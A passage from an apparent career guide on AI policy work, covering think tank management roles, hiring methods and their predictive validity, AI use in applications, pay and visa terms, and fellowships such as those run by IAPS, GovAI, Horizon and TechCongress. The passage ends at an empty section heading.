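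IAPS wanted a manager to run its four-person International Strategy team, keep the team's plans for influencing policy up to date as events changed, and lead its dealings with government agencies, AI companies and other think tanks. Candidates needed a good knowledge of AI policy, but not deep expertise in both strategy and China, since the job was mainly to help others do that work.

GovAI's *DC Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*, from August 2026, describes a third version. This manager supervises about ten newcomers on three-month fellowships and meets each one every week. The manager keeps the projects and job searches moving, while a separate supervisor who knows the subject comments on the research. GovAI's *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)* was open for applications in Britain until late September.

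| | GovAI, 2025 | IAPS, 2026 | GovAI Washington, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible for | Research scholars and support for all researchers | A four-person team | About 10 fellows at a time |
| Sets research direction | Only with a strong research background | Yes | No, but comments on plans |
| Leads outreach to government | No | Yes | No |
| Pay | £71,000–£93,000 | $110,000–$130,000 | $105,000–$150,000 |

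IAPS counted supervising fellows as management experience, which gives researchers who have never had staff a way into the job. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that a good research manager doesn't need to have been a great researcher. This seems right for the GovAI posts, where much of the job is noticing that someone is stuck and getting them to say so. It is less obviously right for the IAPS post, because a manager who can't recognise a weak argument will let the team publish it.

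### Why a shortage of managers keeps juniors out

A think tank that can afford a junior researcher may still be right not to hire one, because someone has to help choose the project, read the drafts and catch errors, such as crediting an agency with a power it lacks. Teichman's interviewees told MATS Research that senior researchers can do this for only a few people before the quality drops. Organisations therefore hire people who need little supervision, which in practice means experienced people. The applicants they turn away don't get that experience, so fewer people can supervise the next group.

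In GovAI's Washington fellowship, the manager meets each fellow weekly. If each meeting takes an hour, including preparation and notes, ten fellows take up a quarter of the manager's working week, and the post also includes selection, events and career advice. Each fellow needs a subject supervisor too. Ten more fellows would require another manager and up to ten more supervisors, most of them busy researchers.

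Permanent teams need even more managers. If GovAI's American policy team grew to 30, as planned, and worked in groups of four, as at IAPS, it would need seven or eight managers. GovAI could promote its best researchers, but it would lose much of their research.

In AI governance, Rethink Priorities told Clarke in 2023 that a lack of research managers had held back its growth until it hired one. Most other evidence of this problem comes from technical AI safety, where supervision isn't the only obstacle to hiring. Some large organisations told Teichman that they had people free to supervise but couldn't hire because of internal limits on staff numbers.

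AI tools may make it harder for beginners to find work. Teichman's interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, because experienced engineers notice when an AI system has written bad code, while junior ones often accept it. Demand for junior policy researchers could fall for the same reason. A senior researcher can spot a wrong claim about export law in a fluent AI draft, but a beginner may pass it on to an official.

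### The other staff behind the research

Programme staff run fellowships, events and training. IAPS's *(Senior) Programs Associate* advert from early 2026 offered $70,000 to $110,000 for work that ranged from coaching fellows to building the databases that track thousands of applications. The team also answers dozens of requests from other organisations for names of possible recruits, and was considering workshops to bring together technical organisations in California and policymakers in Washington. Applicants for the junior grade needed only a year of relevant experience. Someone in this job gets to know most of the field quite quickly, which may help a newcomer as much as a publication would.

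Operations staff handle money, contracts, hiring and the other work that keeps an organisation running. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* separates "hard" operations, such as finance and law, from "soft" operations, such as running programmes. An accountant can come from almost any field, but a programme manager has to know the think tank's field well enough to choose speakers who are useful rather than just famous. A good head of operations can free an organisation to take on several more researchers, but senior people are scarce. The review found that candidates tended to be either committed to the mission but inexperienced, or experienced but indifferent to it. The work becomes more specialised as think tanks grow. For example, GovAI's *Hiring Specialist* post was for running recruitment rounds, and its *People Operations Manager* was to be among the first team leaders in an expanding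 operations department in 2026.

Editors and communications staff put research into a form that people will read. GovAI's *(Senior) Research Editor* describes a bottleneck that more editing would relieve. A think tank with this problem gains little by hiring another researcher, because the new drafts would also have to wait for editing.

Engaging with government is sometimes a separate job and sometimes part of a researcher's. It includes finding out what officials need, keeping in touch with them between reports, and sitting on the bodies that write the rules. GovAI staff have vice-chaired the group that drafted the risk management part of the EU's Code of Practice, and sit on two bodies that advise on the AI Act. Teichman's interviewees thought social skills often separated successful policy candidates from equally analytical ones who struggled. They meant the ability to work with opponents,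 accept half of what they asked for, and try again the following year.

### Whether to specialise early

People starting out get conflicting advice about how much of this they should learn before choosing a subject. 80,000 Hours tells them to "focus on career capital rather than specialisation", meaning the skills, contacts and reputation that make later jobs easier to get. Most entry-level policy jobs don't involve AI, and an intern in Congress may spend much of the day answering the phone. But interns see how laws get made and meet people who will later run offices, and a strong performer can move from intern to an influential policy job in two or three years. 80,000 Hours thinks that three years on a congressional staff often signals more practical policy knowledge than three years at a think tank. The findings on what junior researchers lack support this advice, since much of what they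 don't know about government is hard to learn from reading.

The opposite advice is to learn a great deal about one important subject that few others understand. Employers told Clarke that this was often very valuable, and gave AI hardware, information security and the Chinese AI industry as examples. Officials can do more with a recommendation that tells a particular office which clause to change than with one to make AI agents safer, and it usually takes a specialist to know that the clause exists. A narrow subject also gives a beginner clearer feedback. The first contract officer to read a draft will point out a misunderstood procurement rule, whereas an error in a theory about the future of international order can go unnoticed for years. If the subject proves unproductive, the researcher can at least report that and save others time.

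Wildeford, the co-founder of IAPS, writes in *Policy career planning in the age of imminent superintelligence* that specialising needn't take long. Many AI policy problems are so new that nobody has more than a couple of years' head start, and on some a newcomer can read nearly everything in a few months. He has seen many people go from knowing very little to being a leading expert on a narrow subject in 12 months. He presumably remembers the successes better than the people who tried and gave up, so reaching that level in a year is probably a better result than most people get.

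Whether broad experience or narrow expertise is more useful depends heavily on how soon the decisive choices will come. In the summer of 2026, Wildeford thought AI systems would probably be able to do all the work of AI research and development in about four years, with roughly a 10% chance that they could within one. Someone who becomes a congressional intern in January 2027 and advances as fast as 80,000 Hours thinks possible would reach an influential post in 2029 or 2030, which would leave little time if Wildeford is right. Someone who instead spent a year becoming an expert on a narrow subject would be ready in early 2028. If the important decisions are still 15 years away, the intern's broad experience would have much longer to become useful, and the expert's subject might be obsolete by then.

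But short timelines don't favour only specialists. Wildeford also tells people to prepare broadly, stay close to where opportunities to influence policy arise and reconsider their plans every few months. He compares the coming years to March 2020, when some of the people who mattered most had spent years on pandemic plans, while others had no special preparation but were well placed and reacted quickly. 80,000 Hours makes an exception for people who expect the main decisions within three to five years. It advises them to move into AI work sooner, while still building career capital, and to choose a short master's degree over a doctorate. The two sides therefore disagree less than the slogans suggest, since both reject a long doctorate for most people who want to influence policy soon.

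A newcomer can also reduce the risk by choosing a narrow subject that involves learning something more general. In the invented example, the military might drop its plan for AI supply agents after a year. The researcher's work on log design would then lose most of its value, but the researcher would still know how the Pentagon buys software and would know some of the people who buy it.

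## How candidates are selected

Employers have only an application form, a few hours of work and one or two conversations to judge whether a candidate can do the job. The newer AI think tanks rely heavily on work tests, which are timed tasks resembling the job. Research on hiring supports this, but it has also found that even good methods predict job performance less well than psychologists believed for decades.

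### From advert to offer

In early 2026 IAPS used four stages to choose staff for its fellowship and events: application questions, a work test based on situations from the job, interviews with the team, and reference checks. It asked applicants to spend no more than two hours on the form and to leave out cover letters, photographs and details such as their age. To be fair to all applicants, hiring staff refused to meet any of them outside the process. When hiring researchers in August 2025, IAPS used the same order with a written task, and aimed to finish each stage within two weeks, so the whole process could take two months.

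GovAI's *Research Scholar* (2026) advert, for a one-year visiting post, adds a test of abstract reasoning before the work test. GovAI pays candidates for the work test, which helps people who would have to take time off to do it. Candidates for its longer research fellowships may also have to write a plan for their first two years. When LawAI wanted someone to run its recruitment, candidates started with a form and a short call, then did a work test of about two hours. Senior candidates would also do a one-day trial.

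CNAS uses a traditional Washington hiring process. Applicants for its *Fellow / Senior Fellow, Technology and National Security Program* post send a cover letter and a CV, and CNAS may later ask for references and other material.

| | First screening | Test | Later stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS, programme staff | Application questions | Work test | Interviews, references |
| GovAI, research scholar | Written application, reasoning test | Paid work test, sometimes two | Two interviews, references |
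| LawAI, head of recruitment | Form, short call | Work test of about two hours | Interviews, optional references, one-day trial for senior candidates |
| CNAS, fellow | Cover letter, CV | None listed | References and other material on request |

In their adverts for technical posts, RAND and CSET asked for writing samples with the application. A sample may have taken months and had a good editor, so a work test that candidates complete alone in an afternoon is closer to writing a memo that an official needs the next day. Samples also favour people who have already had a job that let them publish.

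### Closed rounds

IAPS used a faster process in September 2026 to fill its Frontier Security posts. It called this a closed round and asked readers to send the advert to strong candidates instead of posting it publicly. The process was a structured interview and a reference check, possibly with a paid skills test. Applications closed on 20 September, and IAPS hoped to decide by early October.

The main argument for closed rounds is that they save time. In 2025 GovAI described its recruiters' problem as finding the best 30 people among 15,000 applications, a figure that presumably includes applications to its fellowships. At five minutes each, one person would need about seven months to read them all. Employers also trust recommendations. GovAI regards its network as one of its best sources of strong candidates, and LawAI pays $5,000 to eligible people who refer someone it hires. One commenter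 on *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?*, a post about jobs in effective altruism, asked why an organisation should run a full round if people it trusts can already vouch for someone with the right experience.

Closed hiring rounds that rely on personal recommendations can miss qualified people whom nobody involved has met. An official in a state government may know more about procurement than anyone an IAPS researcher knows, yet never hear of the vacancy. In a field where many people already know each other, closed rounds also make new staff more likely to resemble existing ones.

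The most detailed evidence on networks comes from a 2018 hiring round for research analysts at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded CSET. In *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting*, Luke Muehlhauser reported that 90% of the 58 applicants who did best on the work tests had heard of the job through several sources in the foundation's existing networks, and none had come through "cold" messages to strangers. This seems to support closed rounds, though Muehlhauser also suspected that one of the tests favored applicants who already knew certain ideas, which people in the foundation's networks were more likely to know.

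He thought three of the five people hired might not have applied without personal encouragement. That is a reason to approach good candidates, but an employer can do so in an open round too, so it doesn't justify keeping the advert from everyone else.

Recruitment figures from Mieux Donner (2026), a small French charity that directs donations to effective causes, support open rounds. Two of its four finalists were among 60 applicants from a specialist French job board. The other two were among 237 people who came mostly through outreach and referrals, and none of the 76 applicants from LinkedIn became finalists. The numbers are small, but a closed round would probably have missed half of the finalists. Mieux Donner recommends holding a public round at least once a year. A closed round makes most sense when a think tank needs someone within weeks and the plausible candidates are few and well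 known. It is much harder to justify for junior posts, since most people who could do these jobs don't yet know anyone in the field.

### How well selection methods predict performance

Psychologists judge a selection method by its predictive validity, the correlation between candidates' scores and their later job performance, usually as rated by a supervisor. A validity of 1 would mean that the scores ranked candidates perfectly, and 0 that selecting by score was no better than choosing at random.

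For more than twenty years, the standard figures came from a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, which has been cited over 6,500 times. Work samples, the researchers' name for work tests, scored highest, at 0.54. Structured interviews and tests of general cognitive ability followed at 0.51. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and the interviewers score the answers on a scale they agreed beforehand. Unstructured interviews, which have no set questions, scored 0.38.

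*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) argued that most of these figures were too high because of a statistical correction. Suppose an employer hires everyone who scores in the top half on a test, then checks whether scores predict performance. It can only check the people it hired, whose scores vary less than those of the full applicant pool. This range restriction makes the correlation look weaker than it would be across all applicants, so researchers adjust the figure upwards, in this example by 67%.

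But in about 80% of the studies, researchers tested current employees instead of applicants. The employer had usually hired these people without using the test, so their scores varied almost as much as applicants' scores would. Sackett and colleagues calculated that the adjustment in such cases should usually be below 10%. Earlier researchers had worked out large adjustments from the few studies of applicants and applied them to all the rest. The 67% adjustment would raise an observed correlation of 0.24 to 0.40, while the smaller one would raise it to no more than about 0.26. Sackett and his colleagues admitted that they had made the same mistake in their own research and taught it to their students.

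The revision ranked structured interviews first and cut the validity estimate for work samples by more than a third. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the old and new estimates side by side. It also reports how much validity varies between workplaces, which matters to an employer that can't know whether its own interview has average validity.

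| Method | Validity, 1998 | Validity, 2022 | Level it should exceed in about 90% of workplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

Structured interviews predict job performance better than work samples on average, but less consistently, so a badly designed one may be worse than an ordinary work test. Unstructured interviews do poorly on both counts. Years of experience, which almost every think tank advert mentions, predict very little. This matters less at IAPS and RAND because they use experience mainly as a minimum, and IAPS was willing to consider exceptional people for senior posts with less than the usual five years.

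*Validity of constructed‐response situational judgement tests in health professions education*, a review of tests for choosing students, describes the right size of the correction as "actively debated", with some critics arguing for at least 30% and others for more than 70%. If these critics are right, the true figures lie between the two columns.

### What a better method is worth

The difference between 0.42 and 0.19 is easier to judge as a gain in performance. For a single method:

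Expected gain = validity × average score of the people chosen

Both the gain and the score are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people differ, and the gain is relative to the average applicant. If scores follow the usual bell curve and an employer takes the top 5%, those people score 2.06 standard deviations above average. The results are:

- Structured interview: 0.42 × 2.06 = 0.87
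- Work sample: 0.33 × 2.06 = 0.68
- Unstructured interview: 0.19 × 2.06 = 0.39

Someone 0.87 standard deviations above average would do the job better than about 81% of the applicants. The figure is 75% for the work sample and 65% for the unstructured interview. With the 1998 validities, someone chosen by work sample would have been 1.11 standard deviations above average, or better than 87% of the applicants. So an employer gains a good deal from either of the two better methods, but will still often hire the wrong person.

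The calculation assumes that performance rises at a constant rate with score, that the employer uses only one selection method and chooses strictly by score, and that everyone offered a job accepts. In practice, a think tank may get 1,000 applications and interview 20 people. Those 20 have already got through an application form and a test, so they differ less than the full pool did, and the interview can improve the selection less than the calculation suggests.

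Using several methods together recovers much of the lost accuracy. Sackett and colleagues looked at every combination of five common methods, including structured interviews and cognitive tests, and found an average validity of 0.47 with the new figures, against 0.51 with the old ones. IAPS's usual work test followed by an interview therefore looks sensible. In its closed round, IAPS made the skills test optional but kept the structured interview, the method with the best average record.

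These figures make GovAI's abstract reasoning test harder to defend, at least when used alone. It resembles a cognitive ability test, for which Sackett and colleagues cite a newer estimate of only 0.23. In American data, the average gap between Black and white candidates was also larger on cognitive tests (0.79 standard deviations) than on any other method they compared, including work samples (0.67) and structured interviews (0.23). But a reasoning test is quick to mark, which helps GovAI get through thousands of applications. It also doesn't require knowledge of the field, whereas Sackett and colleagues warn that work samples and knowledge tests are a poor fit for jobs where people are supposed to learn the skills after they start.

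All these averages cover many kinds of job, and the work samples in the older studies did not include policy memos written at home with help from an AI model.

### Two hiring rounds in numbers

Open Philanthropy's 2018 search was unusually thorough. It announced the posts in February, screened CVs, set three paid work tests that candidates did remotely, and held interviews. It then invited 17 people to a paid three-month trial, and twelve took part, starting in September. The foundation hired four of them, plus one person who did so well on the tests that it waived the trial.

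More than a hundred applicants had very strong CVs and seemed committed to the foundation's aims, but Muehlhauser wrote that in most cases the foundation couldn't tell who would suit the job until about two months into the trial. Much of the work was new, so staff had no finished examples to show people and no settled idea of what good work looked like. The tests borrowed from GiveWell were fairer and more reliable because GiveWell had refined them over years, but they were less like the job. Trialists found the programme stressful, and the foundation decided not to repeat it on that scale.

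Think tanks that hire generalists have the same difficulty, since a new researcher may have to work on a question nobody has studied. The foundation could afford to find out by paying 12 people for three months, but most think tanks can't.

AI policy organisations rarely publish figures for each stage of a hiring round. Mieux Donner did in 2026. Its work is quite different, but it recruits partly from the same effective altruism circles and used similar methods. It planned to hire two people and hired three, one of them part-time.

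| Stage | Entered | Passed | Share who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written application | 424 | 189 | 45% |
| Practical tasks | 163 | 27 | 17% |
| Working session with staff | 27 | 9 | 33% |
| Final interview | 9 | 4 | 44% |

The practical tasks did the most to separate candidates. Scores on the written application had almost no correlation with scores on the tasks, but these figures don't quite support Mieux Donner's conclusion that a realistic sample of work is the best predictor an employer has. Only people who had passed the application went on to the tasks, so range restriction would have weakened the correlation here too. The charity also compared two stages of selection with each other, and couldn't yet compare either with how well the new staff did their jobs.

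The figures are a good reason to spend less time on application forms. Reading 424 applications took about 35 hours, at roughly five minutes each, while marking the practical tasks took about 20. The charity spent roughly 160 hours on the whole round, including design and outreach. One person did nearly all the work while running the organisation, and some candidates waited close to three weeks for a reply.

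Mieux Donner also tested its consistency by marking five applications again a month later, without looking at the first scores. None of the scores changed significantly. It credits this to having written down in advance what an answer worth 6 or 8 out of 10 would look like. Other employers could write such standards with very little effort, and doing so is a large part of what makes an interview structured.

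### AI help in applications and tests

Anyone can now get a competent policy memo from an AI model in a few minutes, so employers have to decide whether a test should measure the candidate alone or the candidate using a model. The 2026 adverts from IAPS, GovAI and LawAI contain no rule on this, though the instructions for a particular test may. Banning AI models would make the test less like the job, at least at IAPS, which gives staff a budget for AI tools.

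Mieux Donner allows applicants to use AI but makes it hard to benefit from a generic answer. Before each round, it puts its questions to the leading models and sets the marking scale so that a typical ChatGPT answer gets about 5 out of 10. Applicants also lose points for text that reads like unedited AI output. Sixteen of the 43 who lost two points for an awkward phrase or two still passed the first stage, compared with two of the 16 who copied the structure of a model's answer and none of the seven who pasted in a whole answer. Mieux Donner did not object to candidates who used AI well, for instance by giving the model the charity's website to work from.

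This approach needs constant upkeep. By the next round, newer models could answer some of the charity's questions well, and the charity expects to find fewer and fewer tasks that a talented person can do in half an hour but a model can't. Employers may come to rely more on work they can watch, such as Mieux Donner's 70-minute session with candidates or LawAI's one-day trial.

TechCongress, which places technologists in the US Congress, doesn't ban AI either. Its programme manager, Aleena Khan, accepts in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* (2026) that a ban wouldn't stop people from using AI, and that AI can help them edit a policy memo. But she says it is noticeable when a model has answered the personal questions, and points out that every applicant has access to the same models. An applicant who relies too heavily on one is likely to sound like many of the others.

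The British government is stricter. The UK Civil Service's *A candidate's guide* allows applicants to use AI to research the employer, clarify their ideas and check their grammar, but not to invent experience or complete tests of judgement and numeracy. For the Fast Stream, its graduate scheme, the Civil Service forbids generative AI in all tests and assessments and may withdraw the application of anyone it suspects of using it. People applying to both think tanks and ministries therefore have to check the rules for each.

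Some organisations also use AI to judge applicants. The fellowship programme MATS reports in *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) that, before any expert read applicants' work, a language model screened out those who clearly fell below its minimum standard and models scored the rest. Human mentors then chose among those who remained.

### Pay, contracts and eligibility

The terms vary as much as the tests do.

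| Post | Annual pay | Contract | Location | Visas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS researcher or senior researcher, 2025 | $60,000–110,000 or $111,000–220,000 | Permanent | Remote | Help with US or UK visas in some cases |
| IAPS programme staff, 2026 | $70,000–110,000 | Permanent | Remote, Washington preferred | No US visas |
| IAPS security researcher or senior researcher, 2026 | $71,000–100,000 or $101,000–200,000 | One year, may become permanent | Remote, Washington preferred | Not stated; hires in most countries |
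| GovAI research scholar, 2026 | £75,000–95,000 or $100,000–150,000 | One year, not renewable | London or Washington preferred | UK visas; US visas only exceptionally |
| LawAI head of recruitment, 2026 | $90,000–180,000 | Permanent | Remote | Help in some cases |
| CNAS fellow or senior fellow | Not stated | Three years | Washington | Must already have the right to work in the US |

Experience and location determine where a person falls in these salary bands. IAPS adds 10% for staff in Washington or San Francisco and 5% for those in London, because they can meet policymakers and companies in person. GovAI's London range is about $100,000 to $127,000 at the exchange rate it used in a 2025 advert. Its scholars in London and Washington start at about the same salary, but the Washington range goes more than $20,000 higher. Even the bottom of the London range is well above what the UK AI Security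 Institute offered its policy analyst in 2025. AI companies generally pay more than any of these employers.

A one-year contract works partly as a long trial. If Open Philanthropy needed two months of full-time work to judge a generalist, a think tank that hires after one interview and a reference check has good reason to be cautious. But the new researcher may have to start looking for another job after eight or nine months. IAPS told candidates that exceptional people might be able to negotiate a permanent post from the start. GovAI's scholars can't renew, but they can apply for research fellowships with renewable two-year contracts. GovAI wrote in its 2025 annual report that it was increasingly offering scholars the chance to stay, and named three who had become fellows.

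People without the right to work in the United States will usually find it easier to get a job in Britain. GovAI routinely sponsors British visas but warns that it often can't support an American one. In 2018, about 40% of applicants to Open Philanthropy, and 30% of the 58 who did best on its tests, would have needed a visa to work in the United States. Some people can avoid needing a visa by working remotely, since IAPS can employ them where they already live, but they will find it harder to get to know officials in Washington.

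Nationality is a bigger obstacle for candidates who hope to move into government later. Many think tanks are open to foreigners, but most American federal jobs require citizenship, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*. Permanent residents can hold some congressional staff posts. Under the European nationality rules, a French researcher at GovAI in London could apply to the EU AI Office but not for a policy post like the one at the UK AI Security Institute.

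None of the adverts in the table lists a security clearance, which is government permission to see secret material, as a requirement. Americans need an agency or a contractor to sponsor them for one, and the United States very rarely gives foreigners access to classified information. A foreign researcher can therefore write about military AI for IAPS or GovAI using public sources, but would have little chance of following an American colleague into a job at the National Security Council.

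## Fellowships as a way into the field

A fellowship is a fixed-term, usually paid position in research or policy work, with training or mentoring. It lets an organisation see how someone works over months instead of hours. Fellows can also gain what employers ask for and newcomers often lack, such as a published paper and a reference from someone employers know.

### How a fellow becomes a candidate

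Being chosen for a fellowship improves a person's job prospects, whatever the programme teaches, because employers can rely on the programme's judgement when deciding whom to interview. In 2025 IAPS chose 29 fellows from over 5,600 applicants, or about one in 193.

A fellowship also gives employers evidence that a CV can't. A mentor who has read a fellow's drafts for ten weeks can tell an employer how the fellow reacts when an argument fails. The project can become the writing sample that RAND and CSET ask for. People who come from law firms or software companies may have nothing else to send, because their work belonged to a client or was confidential.

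Contacts matter because think tanks fill some posts without advertising them publicly, as IAPS did in its closed round in September 2026. Fellows are more likely to hear about such posts, and IAPS can also recommend them when other organisations ask for candidates. GovAI recently advertised for a manager whose first projects might include expanding its "referral pipeline".

Recommendations also help people get into fellowships, so it helps to know someone in the field already. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) invites readers to suggest people for future cohorts.

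### Twelve weeks at IAPS

IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* describes a typical programme, which runs from 22 February to 14 May. Applicants who got past the first form did a written task and a short recorded interview, and the finalists had a live interview in November. IAPS looks mainly for good judgement and an aptitude for understanding what AI will lead to. It doesn't require technical expertise or policy experience, but it does expect fluency in the AI topics it works on.

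IAPS then matches each fellow with a mentor. Fellows state their preferences, but the mentor makes the final decision. In 2026 the mentors included IAPS staff and researchers at RAND and The Future Society, so a fellow may spend ten weeks working for someone at another organization that could later hire them.

All fellows, including those who will work remotely, must spend the first two weeks in Washington. They meet their mentors, receive training on AI systems and policy, revise their project plans, and go to roundtables and briefings with people from the city's policy organisations.

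The other ten weeks depend on the track:

- **Research:** the fellow and a supervisor agree on a question, and the fellow does most of the analysis and writing. The aim is something IAPS or a partner could publish. One fellow wrote a report on how to keep AI systems free of tampering and hidden loyalties, and is now a researcher at IAPS. Another, listed among the IAPS fellows of 2025, drafted a proposal for the United States and China to notify each other of AI incidents.
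- **Applied:** the fellow does several smaller pieces of practical work. Fellows have run policy workshops, helped to assess grant applications and contributed to memos. IAPS recommends this track to people from government, events or grantmaking, and to researchers who want to stop doing research.

Fellows on both tracks meet every week with their mentor and with an IAPS coordinator, who coaches them on their project and on finding a job afterwards. They can also show unfinished work to IAPS staff at weekly sessions. They present their projects in the last week.

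More than half of the previous cohort of IAPS fellows extended their stay by four to 12 weeks, for a total of four to six months. Some presumably had a report to finish and others had no job to go to yet, but IAPS's figure doesn't show how many were in each group.

IAPS is expanding its fellowship quickly. An August 2026 job advert, *Special Projects Manager/(Senior) Associate*, mentions a 30-person cohort every six months and a plan to double the fellowship. The spring 2027 cohort has up to 45 places. Pay has also gone up. Fellows in summer 2026 got $15,000, or $22,000 if they were senior, according to a Rutgers University notice. In spring 2027 they will get $18,000 or $24,000, plus $3,000 if they work from Washington or London.

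### Research fellowships at GovAI, LawAI and RAND

GovAI's fellowship is as long as IAPS's but gives fellows more freedom. At IAPS, most fellows join work their supervisor is already doing, and only a few with an especially strong idea can pursue their own. In GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026*, fellows spent two weeks exploring the subject and then settled on their own research proposal with a supervisor's advice. Joining existing work is safer for a beginner because somebody already wants the result, but choosing a topic is better practice for posts like GovAI's research fellowship, where researchers set their own agenda. However, a fellow has only ten weeks to recover from a bad choice of topic.

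GovAI's Washington fellowship is small, with 13 fellows in autumn 2025 and 17 in summer 2026. Most of GovAI's fellows have been in Britain, where it now also offers an applied track. It introduced this track because employers wanted more operations staff, programme managers and communications people. Organisations such as the UK AI Security Institute and Coefficient Giving have suggested projects for fellows on the track.

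LawAI runs summer and winter fellowships and also takes on research scholars for a year. The scholar posts advertised in spring 2026 paid $100,000 to $175,000, and LawAI expected the most promising candidates to usually have a law degree or another relevant graduate degree. The stated goal was to prepare scholars for later work in AI law and policy.

RAND's centre CAST offers the most flexible fellowships. According to *Fellows, Center on AI, Security, and Technology*, an AI-written summary on an effective altruism opportunities board, they usually last six months but can be renewed for up to three years. They are open to people from undergraduate to mid-career level, and pay in the United States ranges from $40,000 to $200,000. Fellows must be able to get a security clearance, which no other fellowship described here lists as a condition.

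### Placements in government

Horizon and TechCongress place fellows in policymaking offices and pay them during the placement.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit in Washington, places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Its call for 2027, reproduced in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), sets out a slow process:

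1. Applications closed on 30 August 2026, and Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November.
2. From January to March 2027, fellows train remotely and part-time, learning how the federal government works and how to write a memo. They finish with a weekend in Washington.
3. In April and May they apply to possible hosts. Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews, but each fellow still has to win an offer.
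4. They start work, usually in the summer, under the host's supervision.

Junior fellows, who typically have less than three years of experience, can be placed only at think tanks, and their placements last six months. Other fellows' placements last 12 months. Fellows at all levels may be able to renew for a second term. Base pay is $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for the new senior grade.

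Horizon reports that it finds a host for nearly 100% of its fellows. Its training and introductions probably help, but so does the fact that a congressional office doesn't have to pay the fellow's salary. The placement rate therefore shows that offices want free experts, not that they would pay for them. The arrangement has also drawn political criticism because of who funds Horizon.

TechCongress places technologists only in Congress. It had 15 fellows in 2026, and TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* (2026) lists AI or semiconductors among the duties of ten of them. One worked on export controls and chips for the majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, in a year when Congress was considering several chip bills. A think tank fellow with the same interests might have written a memo for that committee without knowing whether anyone would read it.

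In its early years, TechCongress looked for degrees or experience in science and engineering, but according to Aleena Khan, its programme manager, it has since taken journalists, geneticists and economists. Many fellows arrive without government experience. For 2027 it wanted people with two to six years of experience for a ten-month fellowship and at least eight years for a 12-month one, according to an advert that America's Future (2026) circulated. The shorter fellowship paid $78,000 a year and the longer one $100,600 a year.

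The drawback of a placement is that fellows work on whatever the office needs. One 2026 TechCongress fellow helped the House Appropriations Committee run its proceedings more efficiently. That work is useful, but it gives the fellow little to show a think tank that wants an essay on frontier AI.

### Part-time programmes

GovAI's US AI Policy Program is for people who already work in American government or think tanks and need to understand AI better. Each week for 12 weeks, participants spend three hours reading and two hours in evening sessions with experts and one another. The course is free, and those who attend in person get dinner. Three cohorts had finished by November 2026, and a fourth was due to finish in December.

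Any benefit to a congressional aide who takes the course comes when a bill on AI reaches the office and the aide knows which questions to ask. The aide doesn't need a mentor's reference or a new job. Imperial College London runs a similar programme for senior British civil servants. Its *From Theory to Practice* describes how 20 of them spent nine months on problems such as using AI tools in criminal justice, with four sessions in person.

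The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation in Washington, runs the part-time *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship* for people who know a technical subject but have little experience of policy. It takes about five hours a week from the end of September 2026 to the end of February 2027 and pays $5,000. Applicants must already have a policy idea and some notion of who could adopt it. Fellows turn the idea into a memo with help from a mentor, attend a retreat in California, and present the memo to policymakers and others in Washington.

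The 2026 round drew 3,700 applicants, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026). Applications closed on 7 September and the fellowship was due to start on 30 September, which left about three weeks to choose the fellows.

In Europe, the Talos Fellowship combines part-time training with a placement. Conrad's *Talos Network needs your support in 2025* describes eight weeks of training on EU AI policy, a seven-day summit in Brussels, and four to six months at a think tank or similar organisation. Talos pays for the placements, according to *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows* by the Centre for Future Generations, one of the hosts. The network takes 40 to 50 people a year. In *My Experience as a Talos Fellow*, Mason-Williams (2025) recalls being one of 20 chosen from thousands that spring and doing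 the first three months alongside a PhD.

### Length, pay and odds

| Programme | Length | Pay | Places and applicants | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS, spring 2027 | 12 weeks | $18,000 or $24,000, plus $3,000 in Washington or London | Up to 45 places; in 2025, 29 from over 5,600 | Most countries; Washington track needs US work rights |
| GovAI Washington, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $21,000 | 17 places | People with US work rights |
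| RAND CAST | Usually 6 months, up to 3 years | $40,000–$200,000 | — | People who can get a US or UK clearance |
| LawAI scholar, 2026 | 1 year | $100,000–$175,000 | — | Mainly people with legal training |
| Horizon, 2027 | 6 or 12 months, renewable | $78,000 to over $190,000 | — | No policy experience needed |
| TechCongress, 2027 | 10 or 12 months | $78,000 or $100,600 a year | 15 places in 2026 | 2–6 years' experience, or at least 8 |
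| FAS, 2026–27 | 5 months, part-time | $5,000 | 3,700 applicants | Early or mid-career, little policy experience |
| Talos | 8 weeks' training, a week in Brussels, 4–6 months' placement | Paid placement | 20 places in spring 2025, thousands of applicants | Early career |
| GovAI US AI Policy Program | 12 weeks, part-time | None | — | Staff of US government and think tanks |

The fellowships' weekly rates differ less than their totals. IAPS pays a basic $18,000 for 12 weeks, equivalent to $78,000 a year, which is what Horizon and TechCongress pay their most junior fellows. With the supplement, an IAPS fellow in Washington gets $21,000, the same as a GovAI fellow there.

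Competition is severe everywhere, but it hasn't grown as fast as the number of applications. GovAI's applications rose from 9,700 in 2024 to 18,000 in 2025, but it also raised the number of fellows by 125%, to 81, which implies 36 the year before. (The director's introduction to the same report gives 74 for 2025.) An applicant's chances therefore improved slightly, from about one in 270 to one in 220. Many people probably apply to GovAI, IAPS and FAS in the same year, so adding up the three totals doesn't give the number of people trying to enter the field.

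### What the outcome figures measure

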